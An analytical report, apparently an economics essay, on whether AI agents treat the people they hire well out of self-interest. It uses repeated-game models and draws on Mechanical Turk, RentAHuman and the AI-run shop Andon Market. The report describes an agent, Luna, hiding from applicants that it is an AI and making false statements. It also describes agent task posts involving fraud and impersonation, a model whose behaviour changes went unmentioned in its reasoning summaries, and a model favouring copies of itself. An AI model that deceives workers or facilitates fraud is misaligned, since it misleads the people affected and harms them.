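# Will AI agents treat people well because it pays? The incentive argument and its limits

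## What does it mean to say that AI agents will treat people well because it pays?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and can act in the world, for example by sending messages, hiring people or making payments. Its operator is the person or firm that runs it and keeps the money it makes. Agents now hire people for errands, sell to them and buy from them, so how agents behave matters to those people.

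On one view, agents will treat people well out of self-interest, because an agent known for cheating loses customers and workers. Adam Smith told his students that a dealer is "afraid of losing his character", meaning his reputation, and that someone who makes perhaps twenty contracts a day would lose more by looking like a cheat than he could gain by cheating (quoted on the economics blog Cafe Hayek in *Quotation of the Day 5056*, 2025). The economist Robin Hanson applied the idea to machines in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He argued that people need not care much what robots want if robots get it mainly by trading on terms that both sides accept, a condition on which the argument heavily depends.

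In this report, good treatment means what people can complain about not receiving, such as full pay, true statements, safe tasks, refunds they are owed, and fair dismissal. It does not include generosity.

### The parcel pickup

*At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* (Becher, 2026) lists package pickups among the tasks on a marketplace where AI agents hire people. Suppose an agent values having a parcel collected at $50 and promises a person $40 to collect it. The trip costs her $25 in time and fares. She leaves the parcel in a locker that the agent controls and asks for her money. If the agent pays, it ends up $10 ahead and she ends up $15 ahead. If it doesn't, it ends up $50 ahead and she loses $25. Breaking a promise for gain in this way is called defaulting. If the two will never deal with each other again and nobody else will hear of it, an agent that pursues only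 its own gain will default, because defaulting leaves it $40 better off than paying.

Economists call this the hold-up problem. One side must first spend something it cannot get back, and the other side can then change the terms. Instead of refusing to pay at all, the agent could offer her $5 at the locker. Because her $25 is gone either way, she is better off taking the $5.

A person who foresees all this refuses the job, even if she isn't certain that the agent will cheat her. With $40 on offer and a cost of $25, the trip is worth making only if she thinks the chance of payment is at least 62.5%. A default would unjustly move $40 from her to the agent, but it would destroy no value. Her refusal loses the $25 that the two would have gained between them, including $10 for the agent. The incentive argument starts from the fact that an agent that cannot convince anyone it will pay is worse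 off for being free to cheat.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use a "goods game" with the same structure. If buyer and seller both perform, each gets 3. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one performs, the cheat gets 5 and the victim 0. Each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and end up with 1. Rational parties who expect this do not bargain. The parcel job differs in that only the agent can cheat, because the worker has already delivered.

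Other people are in the same position as workers. A customer pays first, so the agent may be tempted to send the wrong thing, send nothing, or delay a refund. Suppliers who ship on credit face the same risk as the parcel worker, usually with larger invoices. The owner of something the agent wants, such as a computer or a piece of land, may have no deal with the agent at all, and the agent then chooses between buying it and taking it. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to Hanson, proposes as a first pass that creatures with the power to take property would do so when its value, less the cost of stealing it, exceeds the value of anything the owner might produce with it.

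### Five conditions

Conduct is incentive-compatible when it serves the agent's own goal at least as well as any available alternative. Paying the $40 in the one-off pickup is not incentive-compatible. The incentive argument is that real dealings differ from the one-off pickup in five ways, which together make honest payment the better choice.

1. The agent needs something that people supply. If it will want more parcels fetched next month, it has willing workers to lose. The test is what happens if agents stop needing human work.
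2. People can find out how the agent behaved. This comes under most strain when one agent deals with thousands of people at once, few of whom know each other.
3. The bad record sticks to the agent. Whether it does depends on how easily an agent can leave or change its name.
4. The agent gives weight to later periods. How much weight is enough is a matter of arithmetic, and the question there is when the prospect of future business makes honest dealing pay.
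5. People can go elsewhere or hit back. Two questions bear on this: what an agent does if it is strong enough to take rather than trade, and whether law and payment rules can supply the incentive where reputation does not.

Not every condition on the list has to hold. A court that reliably makes the agent pay the $40 plus costs would remove the gain from default even if the agent never needed another errand, so a strong enough way of hitting back can stand in for future custom. The other conditions are still needed, because somebody has to discover the default and attribute it to the right agent, and a penalty that arrives next month deters only an agent that gives next month some weight.

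Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives a shorter list. He asks when a very powerful AI that gives human welfare no weight would still refrain from plundering people, and concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI looks only to the short term. He omits discovery and record-keeping because people in his repeated games see what the AI has done, but the parcel worker usually has no way to see the agent's last hundred jobs. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) reports that most agentic systems keep no memory of past conduct from one interaction to the next, so they cannot track reputation. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) warns that reputation alone may fail to discipline an agent when a new identity is cheap enough.

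People who can retaliate against bad treatment also may not do so. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets in which language models played both expert sellers and their customers. Repeated dealing did little to restrain dishonest sellers, because the model customers did not enforce honesty. People may be better at remembering and punishing bad treatment. But more and more of them will shop through their own agents, and sellers' incentive to be honest will then depend on how those agents respond to dishonesty.

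None of the five conditions directly concerns how good the promise was. If the worker has no other offers, $26 is enough to get her to the depot, and an agent that promises $26 and pays it has not defaulted. A reputation for paying what was promised does not raise her pay, though competition for her time may.

### Whose incentive?

"It pays" doesn't specify who benefits. The agent, its operator and the developer that built the model can each gain or lose from what happens at the locker, and one can gain while another loses.

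The agent has whatever goal training gave it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares specifying a reward to drafting a contract. Nobody can write either one to cover every case, so we cannot be sure what a trained agent is optimising. If training has left the agent with the goal of closing tasks quickly and cheaply, losing couriers' goodwill matters to it only to the extent that tasks go undone. The agent may then haggle at the locker even if its operator sincerely wants couriers paid.

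If the agent defaults, the operator keeps the $40. An operator who plans to run a delivery business for ten years has good reason to tell the agent to pay, but one who will close the account on Friday does not. Such instructions make a difference. In the expert-seller markets just mentioned, sellers told to pursue their own interest generally produced the lowest total welfare of any group.

The developer wants to sell the model, and a scandal over unpaid couriers might cost it sales. This is probably the most durable of the three incentives, since the developer's reputation is at stake in every deployment. But its customers are operators, not couriers, and an operator choosing between two models may prefer the one that leaves it with more money. Salib and Goldstein describe a related pressure: an AI system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than a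 replacement with an 80% overlap, so the owner will switch off or reprogram the first. That selects for agents that serve their owners, and workers benefit only when treating them well also serves the owner.

### How far agents optimise

Expecting an agent to respond to these incentives means modelling it as an optimiser, something that picks the available action that best serves its goal. Thompson takes this model furthest. He thinks even an AI whose goal nobody understands will economise, because using as few resources as possible gives it the best chance of achieving that goal. He concludes that it will trade whenever trading takes fewer resources than stealing.

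Hadfield and Koh accept part of this. Developers do build AI systems by optimisation, and in some experiments language models choose as expected-utility maximisers would, meaning their choices fit a consistent ranking of outcomes weighted by probability. Other work disputes that these preferences are stable. An earlier draft by Hadfield and Koh also reported that models reasoned poorly about economics. GPT-4 Turbo, the top model in one 2024 test of strategic problems, scored only 33% better than guessing, and in a separate test of profit maximisation almost every model did barely better than guessing. Those models are long out of date. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) finds that current models track reputation and reciprocate strategically without special training, and that this capacity seems to grow with reasoning ability.

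Incompetence, then, is a shrinking part of the problem, but it is still unclear what agents are optimising. Hadfield and Koh cite a model that researchers fine-tuned to write insecure code, and that then also suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. No incentive explains that advice. An agent with a quirk like this might mistreat the courier even when paying her would have served it better, and better incentives would not reliably stop it.

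### Bought treatment and caring treatment

Suppose the agent does pay the $40. If it paid for what it gets in return, its good treatment of the worker is bought. If her welfare counts in its goal for its own sake, the treatment is caring. She gets her money either way, but bought treatment stops when the agent could avoid paying without being found out. It can also stop when a person has nothing left to offer. If the worker breaks her ankle on the depot steps and will never run another errand, an agent whose good treatment is bought has no reason to help her unless future workers will hear about it.

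Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, test the first of these differences experimentally. They placed models in a simulated economy where each earned credits for tasks, paid 10 credits a round for upkeep, and shut down if its balance fell below zero. A model then chose between packages that gave more to itself or more to another model. In the baseline, the other model would not learn of the choice, while in a public version, future counterparties would see a history of the model's decisions. The counterparty's description was the same in both versions, so any change in behavior should come from the value of being seen to cooperate.

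When its choices were public, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave more weight to the other model's credits and gave up more of the tasks it preferred. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 behaved mostly the same whether or not its choices were public. It already valued nearly every counterparty's credits as highly as its own, and it would accept its own shutdown to keep another model running. Perrault and Wilder read GPT-5.6 Sol's cooperation as largely instrumental, except toward models it treated as close to itself, and Fable's as largely not instrumental.

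However, Fable was more willing to let a counterparty shut down if that model was described as spending its spare credits on video games. This is a concern for people whose pursuits an agent might consider unproductive. Fable also began to favour copies of itself over other models when it was told in the prompt that the evaluation would be scored on average credits earned. Operators do something similar when they give an agent a profit target.

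These results concern how models treat other models in an artificial setting, and Perrault and Wilder stress that changing the framing can alter the behaviour dramatically. I have doubts, as others have, about whether the results carry over to couriers.

The method should carry over better than the numbers, since anyone can vary whether an agent's treatment of people is visible and observe what changes. Asking the agent for its reasons is a poor substitute because several of GPT-5.6 Sol's changes in behavior left little or no trace in the summaries of its reasoning.

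## When does the prospect of future business make honest dealing pay?

In the one-off parcel pickup, an agent that pursues only its own gain defaults. Suppose instead that it needs a parcel collected every month, hires a different courier each time, and no one knows in advance which month will be the last. Whether it pays this month's courier depends on how a default would affect its chances of hiring one next month. The condition below was derived for this example and doesn't come from the literature, though the classic results have much the same form.

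### The condition

Let v be what a collection is worth to the agent ($50) and w the wage the agent promises ($40). A fraction p of couriers, the informed share, check the agent's record and turn down the job if the agent has ever defaulted. The others accept. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is what a dollar next month is worth to the agent today, taking into account the chance that the agent will still be running.

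An agent that always pays makes v − w every month. In today's dollars that stream is worth

(v − w) / (1 − δ)

because 1 + δ + δ² + … adds up to 1 / (1 − δ). An agent that defaults keeps the whole of v in the first month, before anybody knows. From then on the informed couriers refuse, so it fills the job only a fraction 1 − p of the time, and since it has no good name left to protect, it defaults on those couriers too. Its stream is worth

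v + δ(1 − p)v / (1 − δ)

Honesty pays when the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ turns the second into (1 − δ)v + δ(1 − p)v, which simplifies to v − δpv. So the agent pays when v − w ≥ v − δpv, that is, when

δp ≥ w/v

For the pickup, w/v is 40/50, so δp must be at least 0.8.

Patience (δ) and information (p) both have to be high, because the condition depends on their product. If each is 0.9, the product is 0.81, which is just enough for the agent to pay. If p falls to 0.8 while δ stays at 0.9, the agent defaults. Once p is below 0.8, no amount of patience is enough. With p at 0.55, an agent does better by cheating even in the long run, because with a bad record it still gets 45% of its parcels fetched for nothing. That is worth $22.50 a month on average, while an honest agent makes $10.

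The table gives the largest wage that the agent would actually pay on a job worth $50 to it.

| Informed share (p) | δ close to 1 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50.00 | $45.00 | $40.00 |
| 0.9 | $45.00 | $40.50 | $36.00 |
| 0.8 | $40.00 | $36.00 | $32.00 |
| 0.55 | $27.50 | $24.75 | $22.00 |

The trip costs the courier $25, so where the figure is lower than that, the two have no honest deal to make.

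A larger promise is also harder to keep. Keeping a promise of $26 pays if δp is at least 0.52, but for a promise of $48, δp must be at least 0.96. An agent that defaults saves the wage, so a higher wage increases what it gains by defaulting and reduces the future profit it would lose. A courier who knows only what an agent offers therefore has some reason to distrust a generous offer.

### A margin worth keeping

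The best-known version of this argument is about sellers whose customers cannot check quality before they pay. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) model conditions that are very favourable to reputation. No court enforces promises, but every customer hears of any cheating by the next period and stops buying the firm's supposedly high-quality goods, so p = 1 in the notation above. A firm in a perfectly competitive market still cheats, because competition has pushed its price down to its costs and it has no profit from honest trade to lose. The firm keeps its quality up only if its price exceeds the costs it could recover by quitting, and by enough that the future profits are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money" that customers pay for honest performance.

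The condition can be rearranged to give the minimum size of an employer's margin, v − w: v − w ≥ (1 − δp)v. If every courier is informed and δ is 0.9, the agent must keep at least $5 of the $50 the work is worth, so reputation can protect a wage only up to $45. Workers can refuse a bad employer more easily when other employers are bidding for their time, but if the bidding raises the wage to $50, the agent has no future profit to lose and will default.

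Klein and Leffler argue that a market can be both competitive and honest. In their account, firms compete away the extra profit by spending it on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as advertising, an expensive sign with the firm's name on it, or a carpet cut to fit one store. The firm earns an ordinary return on this spending but loses that return if it cheats, so the spending works as collateral. An agent that operates through a week-old account has put up very little such collateral, although its operator or developer may have put up a good deal.

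A firm that cheats will also want to sell more while its customers still trust it. Klein and Leffler show that a high enough premium will still keep a firm honest unless cheating would let it expand enormously. At a real interest rate of 5%, the extra output would have to exceed twenty times what the firm would sell honestly. It is safe to assume that most factories couldn't expand that much, but less safe to assume it of software that hires people by sending messages.

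Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, found that the premium deters sellers from cutting quality and repays them for having built a reputation. In the working-paper version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), the premium equals the per-period interest rate, r, times what the seller would save by dropping to the lowest quality. An employer that defaults saves the wage, so paying is worthwhile only if its margin is at least r times the wage. With a $10 margin on a $40 wage, the agent pays as long as r is no more than 25% a month. This is the earlier condition with p = 1, because δ is 1/(1 + r), which is 0.8 when r is 25%.

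The working paper also treats slow news as equivalent to a higher interest rate. If buyers learn of a cheat only after n periods, the seller can cheat n times before it loses anything, and the condition for the pickup becomes δⁿ ≥ w/v. An agent with δ of 0.95 pays if the news takes four months to reach couriers (δⁿ = 0.81) and defaults if it takes five (δⁿ = 0.77). Forgiving buyers have a similar effect, as do defects that are hard to detect even after purchase, such as those in safety features, which is Shapiro's example. So reputation should protect couriers' pay better than their safety, because a courier knows within days whether she has been paid but may carry parcels for a year before learning that the depot steps are dangerous.

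Minimum standards help for a related reason, because they limit how much the agent can save by cheating. Suppose a platform forces the agent to pay at least $20. Defaulting then saves it $20 instead of $40, and the δp needed for full payment falls from 0.8 to about 0.67. If δp is between those two values, a rule that guarantees only half the wage can lead the agent to pay all of it.

In this model, Shapiro has to assume that new sellers start at the price of the lowest quality, so a good newcomer takes a loss at first and recovers it later. If newcomers could charge more than that, some would sell poor goods for one period and leave, as would old cheats under new names. In *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, Shapiro (1982) adds that reputation rewards quality only after a delay and so can work only imperfectly. Sellers who choose their quality once and for all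 choose a lower quality than fully informed buyers would get.

### Patience allows honesty without guaranteeing it

An agent that meets the condition gains by paying, provided that couriers accept work from an agent with a clean record and informed couriers refuse a known cheat. The derivation assumes this behavior, but the condition doesn't guarantee it. Game theorists have a general result about this, called the folk theorem.

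Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version of the folk theorem for players who discount the future. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that no player can gain by departing from alone. If the players are patient enough, any outcome that gives each of them more than the worst the others could force on them can be an equilibrium, with some technical conditions when there are more than two players. One of their examples is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better in any single period by cheating, whatever the other does. When δ, the weight players give to the next period's payoff relative to this one's, is below one half, both sides cheat in every period. At one half, many other equilibria appear, including one where both cooperate until somebody cheats. But cheating in every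 period is still an equilibrium, however patient the players are.

In the parcel example, the corresponding bad equilibrium is that every courier expects the agent to default and none accepts the job. A courier who accepted on her own would expect to lose $25, so the agent never gets the chance to build a record. This is as true for an agent with a δ of 0.99 as for an impatient one.

Other equilibria are less obviously bad. Suppose the agent hires the same courier every month and pays her two months out of three. She makes $15 in each paid month and loses $25 in the unpaid one, so she averages a gain of $1.67 a month. If both are patient and expect the arrangement to end as soon as either departs from it, neither has a reason to depart. She would much prefer an agent that paid every time, but the folk theorem gives no reason to expect one.

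Couriers who work only once are harder to exploit in this way. *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) studies a lasting player who meets a succession of partners, each of whom plays once and knows everything that happened before. Each partner does whatever is best for her in her own round, because she has no future with the lasting player. A courier who can see from the record that the agent will not pay this month will stay at home.

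Cooperation also depends on who moves first. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that it can last if the one-time partner does, as when the courier delivers before the agent pays, because the agent then has future trades to lose by cheating. If the one-time partner moves second, she has no future trades to lose, so she cheats, and the lasting player expects this and cheats too. An agent therefore cannot easily escape the no-trade equilibrium by paying strangers in advance, since they might keep the money and not deliver the parcel.

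All the better equilibria depend on people finding out about a cheat and then refusing to do business with it. The language models that played customers in the simulated expert markets mostly failed to do this. There is good evidence on whether human workers do it.

### Mechanical Turk

Amazon Mechanical Turk is a website where employers post small online tasks such as transcribing audio or labelling images. Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov (2020), in *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy*, chose it because an employer there could keep finished work and refuse to pay for it, for any reason or none. The worker could not appeal, and the refusal also lowered her approval rating, so she lost access to other jobs. The site had no tool for rating employers, so many workers used Turkopticon, a volunteer-run browser add-on where workers rated employers for generosity, fairness, promptness and communication.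 By November 2013 it held about 106,000 reviews of some 23,000 employers.

In the first of three studies, Benson and colleagues measured how much a good reputation helps an employer. They created 36 employer accounts, gave 12 of them good reviews on Turkopticon and 12 bad reviews, and left 12 unrated. All the reviews were taken from real reviews of other employers. Over three days, the accounts took hour-long turns offering workers 20 cents to find the alcoholic drinks on a grocery receipt. Their summary says that accounts with good ratings recruited about 50% faster than unrated ones and 100% faster than those with bad ratings. Their preferred regression gives smaller gaps, about 35% over unrated accounts and 84% over bad ones. It leaves out the last twelve hours, during which a worker discovered that the reviews were fake and announced it on Reddit. The quality of the work was about the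 same for all three groups.

Mechanical Turk workers respond only weakly to higher pay, so an employer with a bad reputation must offer much more to attract them. Benson and colleagues estimate that to recruit as fast as a well-rated account offering 20 cents, an unrated account would have to offer 37 cents and a badly rated one 59 cents. The weak response to pay also gives employers some power over wages, whatever their reputation.

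The second study tested whether the ratings were accurate. One research assistant picked tasks from employers with good, bad or no ratings, and another, who could not see the ratings, did the work diligently. Over about 600 tasks, the well-rated employers paid an effective $2.83 an hour, against just under $2 for the others, a difference of about 40%. Well-rated employers refused payment on about 1% of tasks, unrated ones on 4% and badly rated ones on 7%. Refusals accounted for only about a fifth of the gap in earnings. The rest arose because the other employers' tasks took longer relative to their pay. Good and bad employers advertised the same average pay, about 28 cents a task, so a worker could not have told them apart by their offers.

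The third study used seven Turkopticon server outages, which lasted ten and a half hours on average. During these outages, little-known employers with good ratings lost workers, while the best-known good employers gained some, presumably because workers turned to employers they already trusted. Almost nothing changed for badly rated employers, as one would expect if Turkopticon's users already avoided them. Benson and colleagues conclude that bad employers relied on uninformed workers. The outages were too short to show whether employers would cheat more if the ratings disappeared for good, and the data covered only promised pay.

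### What 55% informed means

To estimate how many workers were informed, Benson and colleagues asked 100 of them how they decide whether to accept work from an unfamiliar employer. Fifty-five mentioned Turkopticon, so 0.55 is a reasonable value for p, though with a sample this small the true figure could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

Under the condition δp ≥ w/v, even a perfectly patient employer then keeps its word only if the wage is at most 55% of the work's value to it. In the parcel example the limit is $27.50, which is only $2.50 above the courier's costs and well below the original $40. If δ is below about 0.91, the agent would not honour even a promise of $25.

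We can also estimate p from the first study, because what matters to an employer is the share of recruits that a bad reputation drives away. In the regressions that cover the whole experiment, or all of it except the last twelve hours, the badly rated accounts recruited at 40% to 54% of the speed of the well-rated ones, so they lost roughly half their recruits. That fits the survey fairly well. If anything, this estimate is too high for ordinary bad employers, because the planted reviews were unusually harsh, and only about 1% of real employers with a similar number of reviews had ratings that bad.

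Losing half its recruits may also hurt a badly rated employer less than it seems, since on Mechanical Turk it could get the same work done by waiting about twice as long. In the formula, an unfilled job counts as lost. That is true for an agent with a parcel that must leave today, but an agent with ten thousand images to label can usually wait.

Benson and colleagues' own model is more optimistic. In it, uninformed workers refuse any employer they know nothing about, because too few employers are honest to justify the risk. An employer that defaults therefore gets no workers. If 55% of workers are informed, and nobody knows the employer except through its ratings, then under the model's condition an agent would pay the $40 as long as δ is about 0.89 or more.

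The disagreement depends on whether uninformed people turn strangers away, and on Mechanical Turk they did not. Badly rated employers kept hiring, and the total amount of work done even rose slightly when Turkopticon was down. The workers' trust was reasonable. Even badly rated employers paid for about 93% of the tasks in the second study, so a worker who never checked ratings would still be paid for most of her work. But as defaults become rarer, trusting strangers becomes more sensible, and the remaining defaulters find workers more easily.

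That 93% also shows a limit of the simple formula, which assumes that a cheat withholds every wage. Real bad employers withheld about one wage in fourteen and gained mostly by underpaying workers for their time. An agent that does the same gains less from each worker but is harder to catch, and its victims may not be sure that it cheated them.

In the model of Benson and colleagues, some workers know a prominent employer's record without checking ratings. If half the couriers who ignore ratings know the record of the agent's operator, the informed share rises from 0.55 to 0.775, and the largest wage that a perfectly patient agent would pay rises to $38.75. A famous delivery company therefore has much more to lose by defaulting than an unknown one, though on these numbers it would still default on a wage of $40.

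### Whether ratings stay informative

Turkopticon's ratings varied widely and, as the second study found, matched how employers behaved, even though anyone could post a review and nobody verified it. Workers also had a reason not to be truthful. Employers post a limited number of tasks, so a worker who praises a good employer invites others to take the jobs she wants.

Ratings on other sites have been less reliable. Benson and colleagues cite earlier research that found extensive reputation inflation on oDesk, an online labour market where employers and workers rate each other. Both sides posted scores that served their own interests, so a high score came to mean little. They also cite research that found similar biases on eBay, Airbnb and Yelp. When each side rates the other, people may hold back complaints for fear of a bad rating in return. Turkopticon's reviewers were anonymous, which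 limited retaliation. Anonymity would protect a parcel courier less, because an agent that hires one person a month can tell who wrote a complaint about March.

False reviews are a more direct threat, and the first study showed how well they can work. Benson and colleagues gave 24 accounts unearned records, and those with false praise recruited about twice as fast as those with false complaints. No worker exposed the accounts until the third day. A dishonest employer could do the same for profit.

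In the formula, a courier who looks up an agent and finds a false record counts as uninformed. If 55% of couriers check and a fifth of those find a false record, p falls to 0.44. Even a perfectly patient agent would then pay at most $22, less than the trip costs the courier.

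## How have AI agents treated the people they hire?

The employers on Mechanical Turk were people and firms. There is much less evidence about AI agents as employers. Most of it comes from RentAHuman, a website where agents hire strangers for single tasks, and from a shop in San Francisco where one agent manages a small staff.

### Hiring through RentAHuman

RentAHuman went online on 2 February 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human*. An agent connects to it through an API (an interface for software) or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking language models to outside tools. The agent can search for people by skill, location and hourly rate and book one directly, or post a task with a price and wait for applications. The platform holds the money in escrow during the job. The worker sends a photo or location data as proof, which Becher says triggers payment automatically.

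In the parcel pickup, escrow would remove the $40 from the agent's control before the courier set off. How well that protects her depends on who decides that the job is done. Analytics Vidhya's *AI Agents Can Now Hire Real Humans* (2026) describes a process in which the agent checks the result, so the party that owes the money also decides whether it is due. Escrow also protects the courier only if the agent has already accepted her. If she fetches the parcel as part of her application, nobody owes her anything yet.

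A worker can find out very little about who is hiring her. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded all 303 task posts publicly visible on 20 February. Each record gave the poster's ID, display name and type, but the fields the paper lists include no ratings or payment history. The type was "human" for 300 of the 303 posts, including every post that came through the API or MCP. Posters can change their display names, and one account used three, including "Claude". Its ID stayed the same, so volunteers could in principle build a ratings tool on the IDs, as Turkopticon's volunteers did for Mechanical Turk.

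### Half a million workers and 303 tasks

The site signed up workers much faster than it found work for them. Analytics Vidhya reported more than 40,000 workers in launch week, and the site claimed 539,000 within two weeks. On Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, the founder, Alexander Liteplo, claims 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks, or four cents per user per month. The home page advertised 12,049 tasks, but it was probably counting places for workers, because the 303 posts offered exactly that many. A single post can ask for 500 people to follow a social media account.

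Some of Mehta and Deshkumar's counts conflict. They report 50,953 applications in the text but 29,953 in a table. The table's figure is more likely to be right because it equals the sum of the figures for each channel. They also report that 295 places were filled, or 2.4% of those on offer, but elsewhere give a fill rate of 0.8%. Even using the lower application count and the higher fill rate, there were about 100 applications for each filled place.

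*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (Ars Technica, 2026) describes a reporter who earned nothing in two days on the site. Most of the work offered was promotion for AI start-ups, according to speckx's summary of the article in *RentAHuman Platform Review*. This suggests a shortage of worthwhile jobs more than employers failing to pay.

A surplus of applicants is bad news for the incentive argument, which expects a known cheat to run short of willing workers. The condition δp ≥ w/v assumed that one courier considers the job each month, and that a cheat's parcel stays at the depot if she happens to be informed. Suppose instead that n couriers are available, that each has the same independent chance p of being informed, and that the agent needs only one of them. The parcel now stays at the depot only if all n are informed, which has probability pⁿ, so the agent pays when

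δpⁿ ≥ w/v

With three couriers and p at 0.9, the chance that all three are informed (pⁿ) is about 0.73, and even a perfectly patient agent would default on the $40 wage. The median post on RentAHuman drew 29 applications. With 29 couriers available, the agent would pay only if more than 99% of them were informed. Even if competition among them pushed the wage down to $25, almost 98% would still have to be informed.

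These figures are too pessimistic in two respects. First, couriers talk to each other, and if one forum warning reaches all of them, the extra applicants do less to help a cheat. Second, n should count only people who can do the job. Gadget Review found a real $40 parcel pickup on the site that had attracted 30 applicants and was still incomplete. If all the applicants lived too far from the depot, n was zero, and an agent then has good reason to treat any courier it can find well. But about 92% of the posts that Mehta and Deshkumar collected allowed remote work, so distance would not rule applicants out.

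### What the task posts show

Of the 303 posts, 99 (32.7%) came through the API or MCP and the rest through a web browser. Mehta and Deshkumar call this share a lower bound on automated posting, because a program can also operate a browser. It isn't a lower bound on posting by AI agents, since a person can use the API too. The timing suggests automation. About 42% of consecutive posts through the API or MCP came less than a minute apart, compared with 17% on the web, and one account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds. But a simple script could post this quickly too, so the timing doesn't show that AI agents were responsible.

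The two researchers separately judged whether each post raised a security concern, and their agreement was high (κ = 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They then sorted the posts that did into six classes: account fraud, impersonation, gathering information about places or people, fake social media engagement, getting around login checks, and abuse of referral schemes. The six classes total 35 posts, or 12% of all posts, although the paper counts 51 cases of abuse, or 17%, in its test of screening rules. Some came from people using the website, so agents were not responsible for all of the abuse.

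These tasks mainly harm third parties, but they also put the workers at risk. A worker who unknowingly helps with a fraud may be held responsible for it, and she couldn't foresee that risk from an agent's reputation for paying on time.

The study's only observation about pay comes from one of the researchers, who applied for a task that involved following an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot. The poster never accepted the application and never paid. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that posters often take work from applicants and then close the task without paying, because 35 of the 37 posts marked "completed" had no filled places. But those posters may also have given up on the task or hired someone outside the platform. The researchers had no access to private messages, and they do not report whether a person or an agent posted the unpaid task.

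So this study can't show how often agents on RentAHuman default, or whether they default more often than human employers. An audit like the one on Mechanical Turk could measure both.

### Luna as an employer

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by having them run real businesses, gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. The shop, Andon Market, opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Luna runs mainly on Anthropic's Claude models. Andon Labs has used several of them over time, which is probably why news reports disagree about which model it uses.

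Luna advertised jobs on Indeed and held about 20 interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Luna hired two full-time workers. A part-time employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that there were three.

Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. It told one applicant immediately when they remarked that its camera was off, but it left the fact out of the job listing. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* quotes Luna's explanation that mentioning it would "likely deter good applicants". According to a summary of Andon Labs' launch post, *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, Luna also withheld the information when it judged that disclosure would hurt hiring. The incentive argument holds that an employer competing for good workers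 will be honest with them, but Luna gave that competition as its reason for not disclosing. An applicant can't hold an omission against an employer until she discovers it, and by then she may have turned down other work.

Luna also made false statements, including one about selling tea, according to Moneywise, which cites NBC News. It is hard to see what the shop could have gained from this.

The agent, Luna, watched its staff through the shop's cameras. Moneywise reports that footage of a worker on a phone led to a change in the staff handbook. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* describes another incident, in which an employee who was working alone messaged that they were going out. Luna told them to come straight back, used the front-door camera to confirm that the shop was empty, and recorded "a significant performance issue". Many human managers would also object to an open,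 unattended shop, but few could check the door within minutes from anywhere.

Luna's scheduling was much worse than its surveillance. It failed to schedule anyone for opening day, according to SFist (2026). The Next Web reports that the failure came a day later, when Luna lost the schedule and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. In June, two visitors tried to buy something while Luna was offline, but the employee on duty had no authority to take any payment.

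Andon Labs has since opened a café in Stockholm run by another agent, Mona, with similar results. Willison (2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When Mona suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode, but a less experienced barista might have tried it.

### The dismissal

In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The company believes this is the first time an AI boss has fired a person, but the company's own account makes Luna's decision look much less independent than that claim suggests.

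Luna had written a staff handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days could lead to a written warning, and further lateness to reduced hours or dismissal. It then lost track of the handbook. When the employee wrote to say they would be late, Luna replied that this was no problem and told them to travel safely. One Sunday they opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded only 6 of the 17 late arrivals, according to TechFeed, which summarises a report by The Decoder.

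Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was "really the right fit" (The Star, *A real-life Terminator*, 2026). Mint's extracts from the logs show that Luna first proposed a verbal warning because its files contained no earlier formal step. Andon Labs staff replied that formal conversations had already taken place. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

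The Next Web gives a partly different account, in which Luna had issued warnings and arranged extra training for months. That seems inconsistent with the logs, where Luna's first proposal assumed that no formal warning existed.

There are reasons to think the dismissal was fair: the lateness was extreme, the handbook allowed dismissal, and Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human manager would have acted much sooner. But an employee whose boss keeps replying "no problem" has little reason to think their job is in danger, so whether this one had fair notice depends on their earlier conversations with human staff. Luna first proposed following the handbook's order of steps, and dropped that proposal because of what the humans told it about those conversations. If they had been wrong, Luna might well have recommended an unfair dismissal.

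Andon Labs replayed the scenario with other leading models and found that the most advanced would have made the same decision, while weaker ones hesitated more. This is some evidence about how models decide when asked to, but Luna's failure came earlier, when it didn't notice there was a decision to make.

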